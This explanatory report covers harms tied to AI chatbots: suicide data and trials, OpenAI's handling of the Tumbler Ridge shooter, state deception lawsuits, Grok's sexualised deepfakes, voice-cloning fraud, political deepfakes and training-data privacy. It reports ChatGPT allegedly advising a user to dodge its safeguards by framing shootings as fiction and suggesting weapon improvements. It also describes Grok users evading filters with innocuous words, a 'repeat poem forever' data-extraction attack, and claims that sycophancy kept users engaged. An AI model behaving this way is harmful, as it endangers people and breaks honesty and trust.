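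The same reasoning applies to deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people a year die by suicide. About a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025. At the average suicide rate, around 70,000 of these users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would leave behind disturbing conversations with it. If the chatbot raised or lowered that rate by 1%, the number of deaths would change by about 700 a year, but no one could detect this from OpenAI's percentages or a list of tragic cases.

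The figures are more useful for estimating how much work human review would take. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people, the work would fill 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time jobs, and false alarms would add to that. That is a lot of staff, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could hire them, so cost is a weaker objection to human review than privacy. Many users write to a chatbot because no other person is there, and they would not want a stranger to read their messages.

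### Trials and tests

The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that clinicians built for treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, and the gap remained four weeks later.

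Comparing Therabot with a waiting list favors Therabot, because people who know they are receiving treatment often feel better for that reason alone. Therabot also had a kind of oversight that ordinary chatbots lack. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore supports a supervised medical product but provides little evidence about ChatGPT used without supervision.

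*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier afterwards, but less emotionally dependent, than those assigned to open-ended ones.

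Critics usually cite the finding that participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the results also can't show whether the average user would have been better off without it.

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots' replies by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk, but they were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The test used single questions, so it would not have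 detected safeguards that fail only after weeks of conversation.

OpenAI reports that in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version released in August. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%. It also put its latest models' reliability in long conversations above 95%.

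OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and mostly used software to grade the answers. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. But they too preferred the new model, and found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide from it than from GPT-4o. The improvement is probably real, but it also means that people experiencing delusions had been using a model that failed most of these tests, although OpenAI had chosen the tests for their difficulty.

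None of this evidence shows whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. Suicide is too rare for a trial with a few hundred participants to detect a change, and it would be unethical to deliberately expose suicidal people to an unsafe chatbot in a trial.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

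OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company did not report her to the police because it did not find "credible and imminent planning".

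Van Rootselaar opened a second account after OpenAI banned her first. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. The ban had interrupted her access, but OpenAI had not alerted anyone who could visit her home.

Accounts of the internal decision differ. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2026). The people suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's lawsuit adds that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested these claims. If the staff misjudged her, OpenAI needed better criteria or training,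 but if managers overruled them, the reviewers had the time and information to act and lacked only the authority.

Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Eby later said that OpenAI had walked away from mediation, which led witnesses to announce 30 new lawsuits in September (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province filed its own suit that month, arguing that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026)).

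By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting and had asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient threatens. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. The free-speech defence applies better to complaints about ChatGPT's answers than to the complaint that employees read the messages and did not call anyone.

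Some of the complaints concern ChatGPT's answers. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. In November it reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made and later suggested improvements. If these reports are accurate, the lawsuits are about more than a missed warning, because ChatGPT would have helped someone the company had already judged too dangerous to keep as a customer.

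The public may soon be able to read the chat logs. On 3 December the judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep them sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents for a separate investigation (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

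The logs can't show whether reporting her to the police in June 2025 would have stopped her. The police might have found weapons or persuaded a court to intervene, or they might have interviewed her and left. OpenAI points out that the case also involves local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Any of these might also have stopped her, but that doesn't make the company's decision harmless.

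### What the eight states claim

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as deception. The states say OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. They allege that it assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions.

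The states also say that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep people talking, and collected children's data without proper consent. They accuse the company of putting up a façade of safety, citing its unfulfilled pledge to put more computing power into safety research and its app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over.

This approach has an advantage over a suit about a single death because a state may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death. To win on deception, it mainly has to show that what OpenAI told the public differed from what the company knew. A victory for the states would therefore not establish that ChatGPT causes suicide.

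The eight lawsuits are not independent findings. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, and a wider group of attorneys general was already investigating the company by then (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)).

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It cited parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections that adapt the model to the user's age, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens with stronger safeguards. It also said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Its request for common rules is reasonable and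 the newer protections may well work, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI's earlier claims were true when it made them.

### When to tell the police

A company that reported every alarming conversation would mostly report harmless people, even though Tumbler Ridge has made early reporting look obviously right. Novelists write about murder, and angry people say things they don't mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag about 80,000 innocent people, nearly 900 for each attacker it caught.

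If human reviewers then dismissed 99% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the attackers, they would refer about 800 innocent people and 81 attackers. About ten wrong referrals for each right one may be tolerable if police respond with a phone call or a conversation at the door. It is much harder to accept if they arrive with guns drawn at the home of somebody in a mental-health crisis, or if the government uses the same channel to find dissidents.

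Privacy matters even when the police behave well, because people who expect to be reported may hide suicidal or violent thoughts from the chatbot and lose a chance to be directed towards help. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that experts urged caution when Canada's government threatened a new law. For users who are a danger only to themselves, a crisis worker or a trusted contact will often be a better first call than the police.

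These objections are strong against automatic reporting but weaker in Van Rootselaar's case, because staff had already read her messages and OpenAI had judged them serious enough for a ban. The remaining question was whether the company should share what it knew. If two reviewers did consider the threat credible, the risk of a false alarm was a weak reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI now accepts much of this. Its criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She dated some of the changes to "several months" before late February 2026. If the looser criteria were already in force before the shooting, rechecking old bans might have led the company to the shooter in time. Canada's AI minister,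 Evan Solomon, later said that OpenAI would recheck previously flagged cases, but the company did not specifically confirm this (BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

A company that loosens its criteria for reporting can tighten them again when attention moves on. Eby wants a national threshold for reporting. Canada's Bill C-34, which had not become law by late September, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), thinks the bill and existing criminal law would be enough, whereas British Columbia's attorney general has asked for changes to the Criminal Code. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that restricting access to chatbots alone would not settle what a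 company must do when it detects alarming behaviour.

A narrow duty to report seems easier to defend than a broad one. It would apply only after a trained person had read the conversation and found a credible threat to someone else's life, even if the user had not named a date. Companies would have to publish how many reports they made and how many proved unfounded, so legislators could see whether the threshold was too low. According to CIPPIC, Solomon's talks with Altman reportedly covered having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, which would reduce a company's temptation to protect itself by reporting too much or too little.

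Such a duty would have covered Van Rootselaar if the plaintiffs' account of the reviewers is correct. It would not apply to a user who runs a downloaded model on a home computer, because no company would be there to flag or review the conversation.

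## Sexual images, fraud and political deception made with AI

People who use AI to make a fake nude, run a scam or forge a politician's speech intend the harm, so nobody can rely on them to correct the output. Stopping them depends on the model refusing the request, the developer's filter blocking it, a platform's moderators removing the result, or the person it is meant to fool doubting it.

### Four barriers and how they fail

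A model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises what the user wants, so a request in innocent words may get through. xAI, which developed the chatbot Grok, said users obtained sexual pictures of real people by using words such as "paint" and "floss" in their prompts, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

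A filter is separate software that checks the prompt before the model answers, or the picture before the user sees it. It may look for words such as "child", score a picture for nudity, or compare the picture's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from known child abuse images. The list can't be used to catch a picture that a model has just made, because that picture's fingerprint isn't on it.

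By the time moderators remove a picture, other users may have copied it. The last protection is people's doubt that the content is real. A scam or a political forgery can fail if people doubt it, but doubt does little against sexual images. Classmates can pass a fake nude around, and a blackmailer can threaten to publish one, even if everybody knows it is fake.

Someone who downloads a model can remove the first two barriers. The download includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the user can run the model without the developer's filter and retrain it until it stops refusing. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people make with them. The developer can leave nude pictures out of the training data, which makes the model worse at producing them, but users can train it further on such pictures. Platforms can still remove what these users post, but not pictures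 that they keep on a home computer or send directly to the victim.

"Undressing" apps, also called nudifiers, turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Their operators could refuse requests or filter the results, but fake nudes are their product, so it falls to app stores, search engines, payment companies and internet providers to cut them off. The EU's ban on such tools took effect on 2 December 2026, but nine of the ten most popular sites were still online that afternoon, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The sites received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge the law, but the visits show high demand for these tools.

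### Grok in January 2026

Grok had all the usual safeguards in some form when it failed. xAI and the social network X belonged to the same corporate group, so the group controlled the model, the filter and the platform.

From spring 2025, X users could tag the @Grok account under a post and ask it to edit a picture. The result appeared publicly in the same thread. In July xAI switched to a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. Just before Christmas it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's.

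xAI says it began investigating on 28 December, when it became aware that users were making sexual images of people without their consent. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls in sexualised clothing, with estimated ages of 12 to 16. Three days later Elon Musk, who runs both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days the account posted more than 4.4 million images, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported. In the nine days before, it had posted 311,762.

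The companies had not prepared for this. xAI's privacy assessment rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes a "low" risk. The rating relied partly on a limit on how many requests people could make without logging in, and the assessment did not consider that many users might try to make deepfakes at once. xAI also saw no need to assess the @Grok account separately, because it considered the account another way to use functions it had already assessed. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because a picture posted in a public thread does more harm than one only its maker can see.

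EU law required X to assess the risks of its service every year. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

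The companies blame the users, and told the Canadian regulator that people who enter a prompt "bear primary responsibility" for the result. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). By the standard in Ruggie's *Guiding Principles*, xAI at least contributed to the harm, because it built and hosted the tool and ran the account that published the pictures. The users also chose to make the images, and some of them probably committed crimes.

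### How researchers counted the images

Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, got the total number of images from a company that collects posts on X. They then ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out images of women, the other judged whether those were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. The models classified at least 41% of the images as sexualised images of women. Applied to the total, that share gives about 1.8 million in nine days.

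The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the number of such images. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from an eleven-day period. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and the group applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images to get about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000.

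The sample is so large that chance hardly affects the figure of three million. Chance has more effect on the estimate for children, which rests on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The Center counted images of men as well as women, and it included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither team could tell from a picture whether the person in it had agreed. Some users edited photographs of themselves, as Musk did, while one woman could appear in hundreds of pictures that strangers had made. The three million figure is therefore not a count of victims or of images made without consent.

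Other counts suggest the order of magnitude is right. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). At that pace the account would have posted about 1.4 million in nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure is four times the Center's share for children, but it also covers images that aren't sexualised and people who look 18.

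Some of these users would have made the pictures elsewhere, since undressing apps already existed. But one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, and the number of images from @Grok rose fourteenfold within days. Most of that increase probably came from people who would never have looked for a specialist site. The tool was free and in an app they already used, where they could see others making such pictures.

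### What xAI changed

On 8 January xAI began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the @Grok account and began blocking attempts to sexualise real people there. It told the Canadian regulator that on 14 January it had extended the blocks to the rest of X and to the separate Grok app and website. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the blocks were easy to get around or applied only to some kinds of image.

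The public account did improve. AI Forensics found in a follow-up that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen to nearly 10% by mid-January. X later said that violations by Grok had dropped by about half, but the regulator pointed out that X had not disclosed the original number. xAI gave no figures for the app and website.

Reuters got Grok to produce sexualised images even after telling it that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. By then xAI had told the regulator about further measures, including better detection of requests to remove clothing and a ban on image generation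 by free users in one part of the app.

If users had made the same requests, a filter that stopped 99% of the 1.8 million sexualised images that Conger and colleagues counted would still have let 18,000 through in nine days. A developer can also reduce the number of attempts, for example by not putting an edit button on strangers' photographs or by keeping the results private until somebody has reviewed them.

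### What regulators have decided

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in June that both companies had broken privacy law, because they had no valid consent from the people depicted and lacked effective safeguards. The commissioner recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine until they could prove that the safeguards worked. The companies rejected the findings and refused to suspend it, but agreed to annual independent audits and regular monitoring. The commissioner has since called for laws that would allow fines and binding orders.

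Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It narrowed the case to illegal content in October and has not issued even a provisional decision (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover images made in a private exchange with a chatbot (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). The European Commission was still investigating in early December.

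Malaysia and Indonesia acted much faster, announcing temporary bans in January. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia says Grok's published instructions were to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning that someone is underage (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). It also argues that limiting the tool to subscribers merely made the images profitable. SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok. No court has ruled on the claims.

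### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed. It identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. That is 2.8 times as many per month. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. Some images showed children under two.

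The American figures are much larger. US law requires online companies to report child abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The center received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Taken at face value, this would be a fifteenfold rise in one year.

Most of that rise came from Amazon. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the company had filed the vast majority of the 2025 reports after scanning data it had collected to train AI models. The reports counted as "AI-related" because Amazon found the files in training data, so the files could be photographs of abuse rather than images made with AI. NCMEC could do little with the reports because Amazon did not say where the material came from.

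The number of reports depends on how much material exists, but also on how many companies look for it, how hard they look and what they label as AI. A company that installs a better scanner will report more even if its users' behavior hasn't changed. Companies that don't look will report nothing, and nobody files a report about a downloaded model on a private computer.

The IWF's count is a better guide to AI-made images because analysts assess the material themselves. But it depends on how many analysts there are, where they search and what tips they receive. As the pictures become more realistic, analysts will mistake more of them for photographs, which lowers the count. The figures support the conclusion that the problem is growing, but they can't establish a precise rate. They also can't be compared with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 23,000 for Grok, because the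 IWF counts images that are illegal in Britain, whereas that estimate included children in swimwear.

AI-generated sexual images of children can cause harm even when no child was physically abused on camera. Some show real, identifiable children. Hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves said that someone had faked or manipulated the images, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*. Realistic images of invented children can also take up the time of investigators, who have to find out whether a real child needs rescuing.

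### Cloned voices and invented investors

Voice-cloning software uses one model to turn a recording of someone's speech into numbers that describe the voice, and a second model to read out any text in that voice. Microsoft researchers showed in 2023 that three seconds of audio could be enough. A fraudster can take the recording from a social media video, ring the speaker's parents and have the cloned voice say that there has been an accident and the hospital wants money.

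The first two barriers are weak here, because "Mum, I need help" contains nothing a filter would flag as criminal. The developer would have to check that the person whose voice is being cloned had agreed to it. Consumer Reports, an American testing organisation, tried six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no technical means of ensuring consent. Phone companies don't moderate calls the way platforms moderate posts, so the family's doubt is often the only barrier left. Relatives can hang up and ring back on a number they know, which works however good the clone is.

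Impersonation can also defeat checks inside companies. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret payment. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues, and transferred about $25 million. The payment needed a person's approval, but the fraudsters used AI to overcome that person's suspicion. A required call back to the finance office could have exposed the fraud, however realistic the video was.

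Many scams start with an advertisement instead of a conversation. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram show AI-generated or manipulated likenesses of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment, and link to a page that may ask for payment details. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) said that millions of scam advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. These figures cover all scam advertisements, whether or not they used AI. The Commission provisionally found that Meta, which owns both platforms, failed to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk and gave users inadequate tools to report them. Meta can still respond before a final decision.

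The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has the clearest official figures for losses. Americans reported losing almost $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. Complaints that involved AI made up about $890 million of the 2025 total, or roughly 4%. Even if all of those losses happened only because of AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase from 2024.

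The true share could be higher, since a victim can't always tell that a voice was cloned or that a chatbot wrote the messages. It could also be lower. Some victims may mention AI because a fraudster promised them an AI trading program, and many would have lost their money to a convincing human caller anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. For now, 4% is a reasonable estimate of the share of losses known to involve AI, but not of the share that AI caused.

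### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. This was over 3,000 times the 2024 amount. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was low, at most about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind about 90% of the advertisements.

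Many uses were harmless. Some campaigns used AI pictures where they would once have bought stock footage. An AI-made picture of a family at breakfast, for example, doesn't mislead voters about a candidate. Other advertisements were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The $187 million therefore covers spending to promote AI-made advertisements of all kinds, not only deceptive ones.

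Fortune reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose their use of AI. Campaigns approve their own advertisements, so people had reviewed the content in these cases, but the reviewers wanted the deception to work.

### Russian and Iranian campaigns

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two foreign influence campaigns. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the campaigns combined ChatGPT with older methods.

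The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials publicly denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write social media comments, which appeared to draw little attention.

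ChatGPT saved both groups work, but their reach depended on things a chatbot can't supply, such as a centre with real employees and editors willing to publish. An editor who phoned one of the supposed journalists might have exposed the Iranian campaign. OpenAI could ban the accounts because the operators used its servers. If they had used a downloaded model, no company would have had records to examine, so published cases probably overrepresent operators who use commercial chatbots. OpenAI's account is the only evidence for much of this.

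### How many minds change

A campaign can produce a million messages that nobody reads, and people can read a message without believing it or changing their vote. Evidence suggests that the numbers fall quickly at each step from messages produced to votes changed.

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential election on 34,000 people. On average, seeing one moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and the intention to vote for the candidate by 0.7 percentage points. The effects were similarly small for attacks and praise, and for voters of either party. Professional campaigners made these advertisements, and AI-generated ones would have to be far more persuasive to have a large effect. Bengio and colleagues report that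 AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments, which suggests that AI can match human persuasiveness at a lower cost.

Foreign campaigns also struggle to reach people who don't already agree with them. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked a survey of American voters to the posts from Russian accounts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study predates generative AI, which makes posts cheaper to produce and more fluent but doesn't give them a new audience.

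Conversations with chatbots may persuade voters more than advertisements do. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people discuss a presidential election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of the advertisements tested in earlier elections. The shifts were around ten points in Canada and Poland. The chatbots mostly persuaded people with factual claims and evidence, some of it inaccurate.

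These results are the best reason to doubt that the effects will stay small. But the participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, and a campaign can't easily get undecided voters to do that. The effects would matter more if a developer, or someone tampering with the system, gave an ordinary chatbot a political preference and people then asked it for advice on voting.

Small average effects can still decide a close election. If an advertisement shifted 0.7% of a million viewers, that would be 7,000 people, more than the margin in some races, so the research doesn't prove that deepfakes are harmless in politics. The research also shows that figures such as $187 million in spending or 100 planted articles don't measure influence. None of the published figures on the midterms shows that AI changed a result.

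Political fakes can do harm even if they change no votes. The Texas candidate, for example, still had words put in their mouth. Widespread fakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this on more than 15,000 Americans and found that politicians could regain some support by falsely calling a true scandal misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal but not when they had seen a video of it. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was still rare. Warning people to doubt what they see may protect them from forgeries, but it could also help a politician who has been filmed doing something wrong.

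## Harm from how models are built: scraped data, bias, labelling work and data centres

A filter, a moderator or a sceptical reader can act only after a model has produced output. By then the developer has copied people's posts from the web, paid workers to sort disturbing material, and used electricity and often water to train the model. Checking the output can stop a chatbot from repeating somebody's medical history, but it can't give that person a say in whether the developer collected it.

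### From a web page to a chatbot

A crawler is a program that downloads a web page, follows its links and repeats the process on the pages it finds. Scraping means extracting text or pictures from those pages. Common Crawl, a large public archive of scraped pages, covered at least 60 million domains when OpenAI used it for GPT-3. A developer removes duplicates and unwanted sites from the scraped data, then pretrains the model on the rest in data centres full of specialised chips. Workers then write sample answers, rate the model's answers and label harmful text.

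Some harm is in the data before training starts. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was trained on data from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captions and links to pictures. In 2023 researchers found that it linked to more than 1,000 images of child abuse. Someone checking the generator's pictures would not have found them.

Removing personal information from a trained model is much harder than deleting a web page. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports the explanation OpenAI gave four Canadian privacy regulators. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and the model keeps no separate copy of each document to delete. When a person asks for deletion, OpenAI adds their details to a list of things ChatGPT must not output and filters them from future training. It does so only if it can verify that the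 information belongs to that person alone, which is often impossible for someone with a common name.

Such blocks can also fail. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output personal information from its training data by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

### Amnesty International's case for a ban

Amnesty International's May 2026 briefing *Unlawful by design* (titled *Violations in the Shell* on its cover) argues that governments should prohibit many of the best-known generative AI products. Amnesty says these products depend on bulk scraping, which takes personal data without people's knowledge or consent. People keep some right to privacy in what they post publicly, so scraping it interferes with that right. International law permits such interference only if it has a clear basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Amnesty argues that indiscriminate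 collection can never be proportionate, so systems that depend on it are unlawful by design.

Canadian regulators found that more than 99% of the data OpenAI used to pretrain its models came from publicly accessible websites. These included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics. Some of the information concerned children. The investigation covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

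OpenAI argued that it had people's implied consent to use their information. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators rejected this because some of the information was sensitive and because people who posted it years earlier could not have expected anyone to train a chatbot on it. The regulators are right on the second point, since hardly anyone outside the field knew then what a language model was.

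But scraping without consent isn't illegal everywhere. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the regulators who enforce the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. Under its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a company may scrape personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue it, and doing so doesn't override the interests or rights of the people concerned. The draft recommends filters and precise criteria for what to collect. It also tells developers to avoid sites that clearly object, for example through robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October.

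It is harder for developers to justify using data about people's health or political opinions, because the GDPR in principle prohibits processing it. The EDPB suggests that an earlier ruling by the EU's highest court could excuse a company that collects a little of this data by accident, provided it has taken measures to prevent that. That ruling is unlikely to excuse a developer that scrapes a patients' forum, where it should expect to find health data.

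#### The three legal tests

The requirement for a basis in law comes from a treaty that binds states, but most scrapers are companies. Amnesty extends the requirement to companies through the UN's Guiding Principles, which don't legally bind them. A UN committee has also said that states must regulate personal data held by private bodies. This is a good reason to pass or enforce privacy laws, but it doesn't show that a company already breaks international law whenever it scrapes.

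The briefing contains few objections to the aim of scraping. The Canadian regulators accepted that OpenAI's purposes in developing ChatGPT were appropriate and, under Quebec's privacy law, "legitimate, real and important". A ban on scraping that depended on this test of purpose would probably fail.

The argument is strongest on proportionality. The regulators found that OpenAI had collected far more data than it needed, with too few safeguards, and that the benefits at the time did not outweigh the risks to privacy. However, OpenAI has since retired the models involved and begun to mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in its training data. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, the federal regulator considers the complaint conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta consider it unresolved because their laws have different rules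 on consent, and Quebec agrees with them on that issue.

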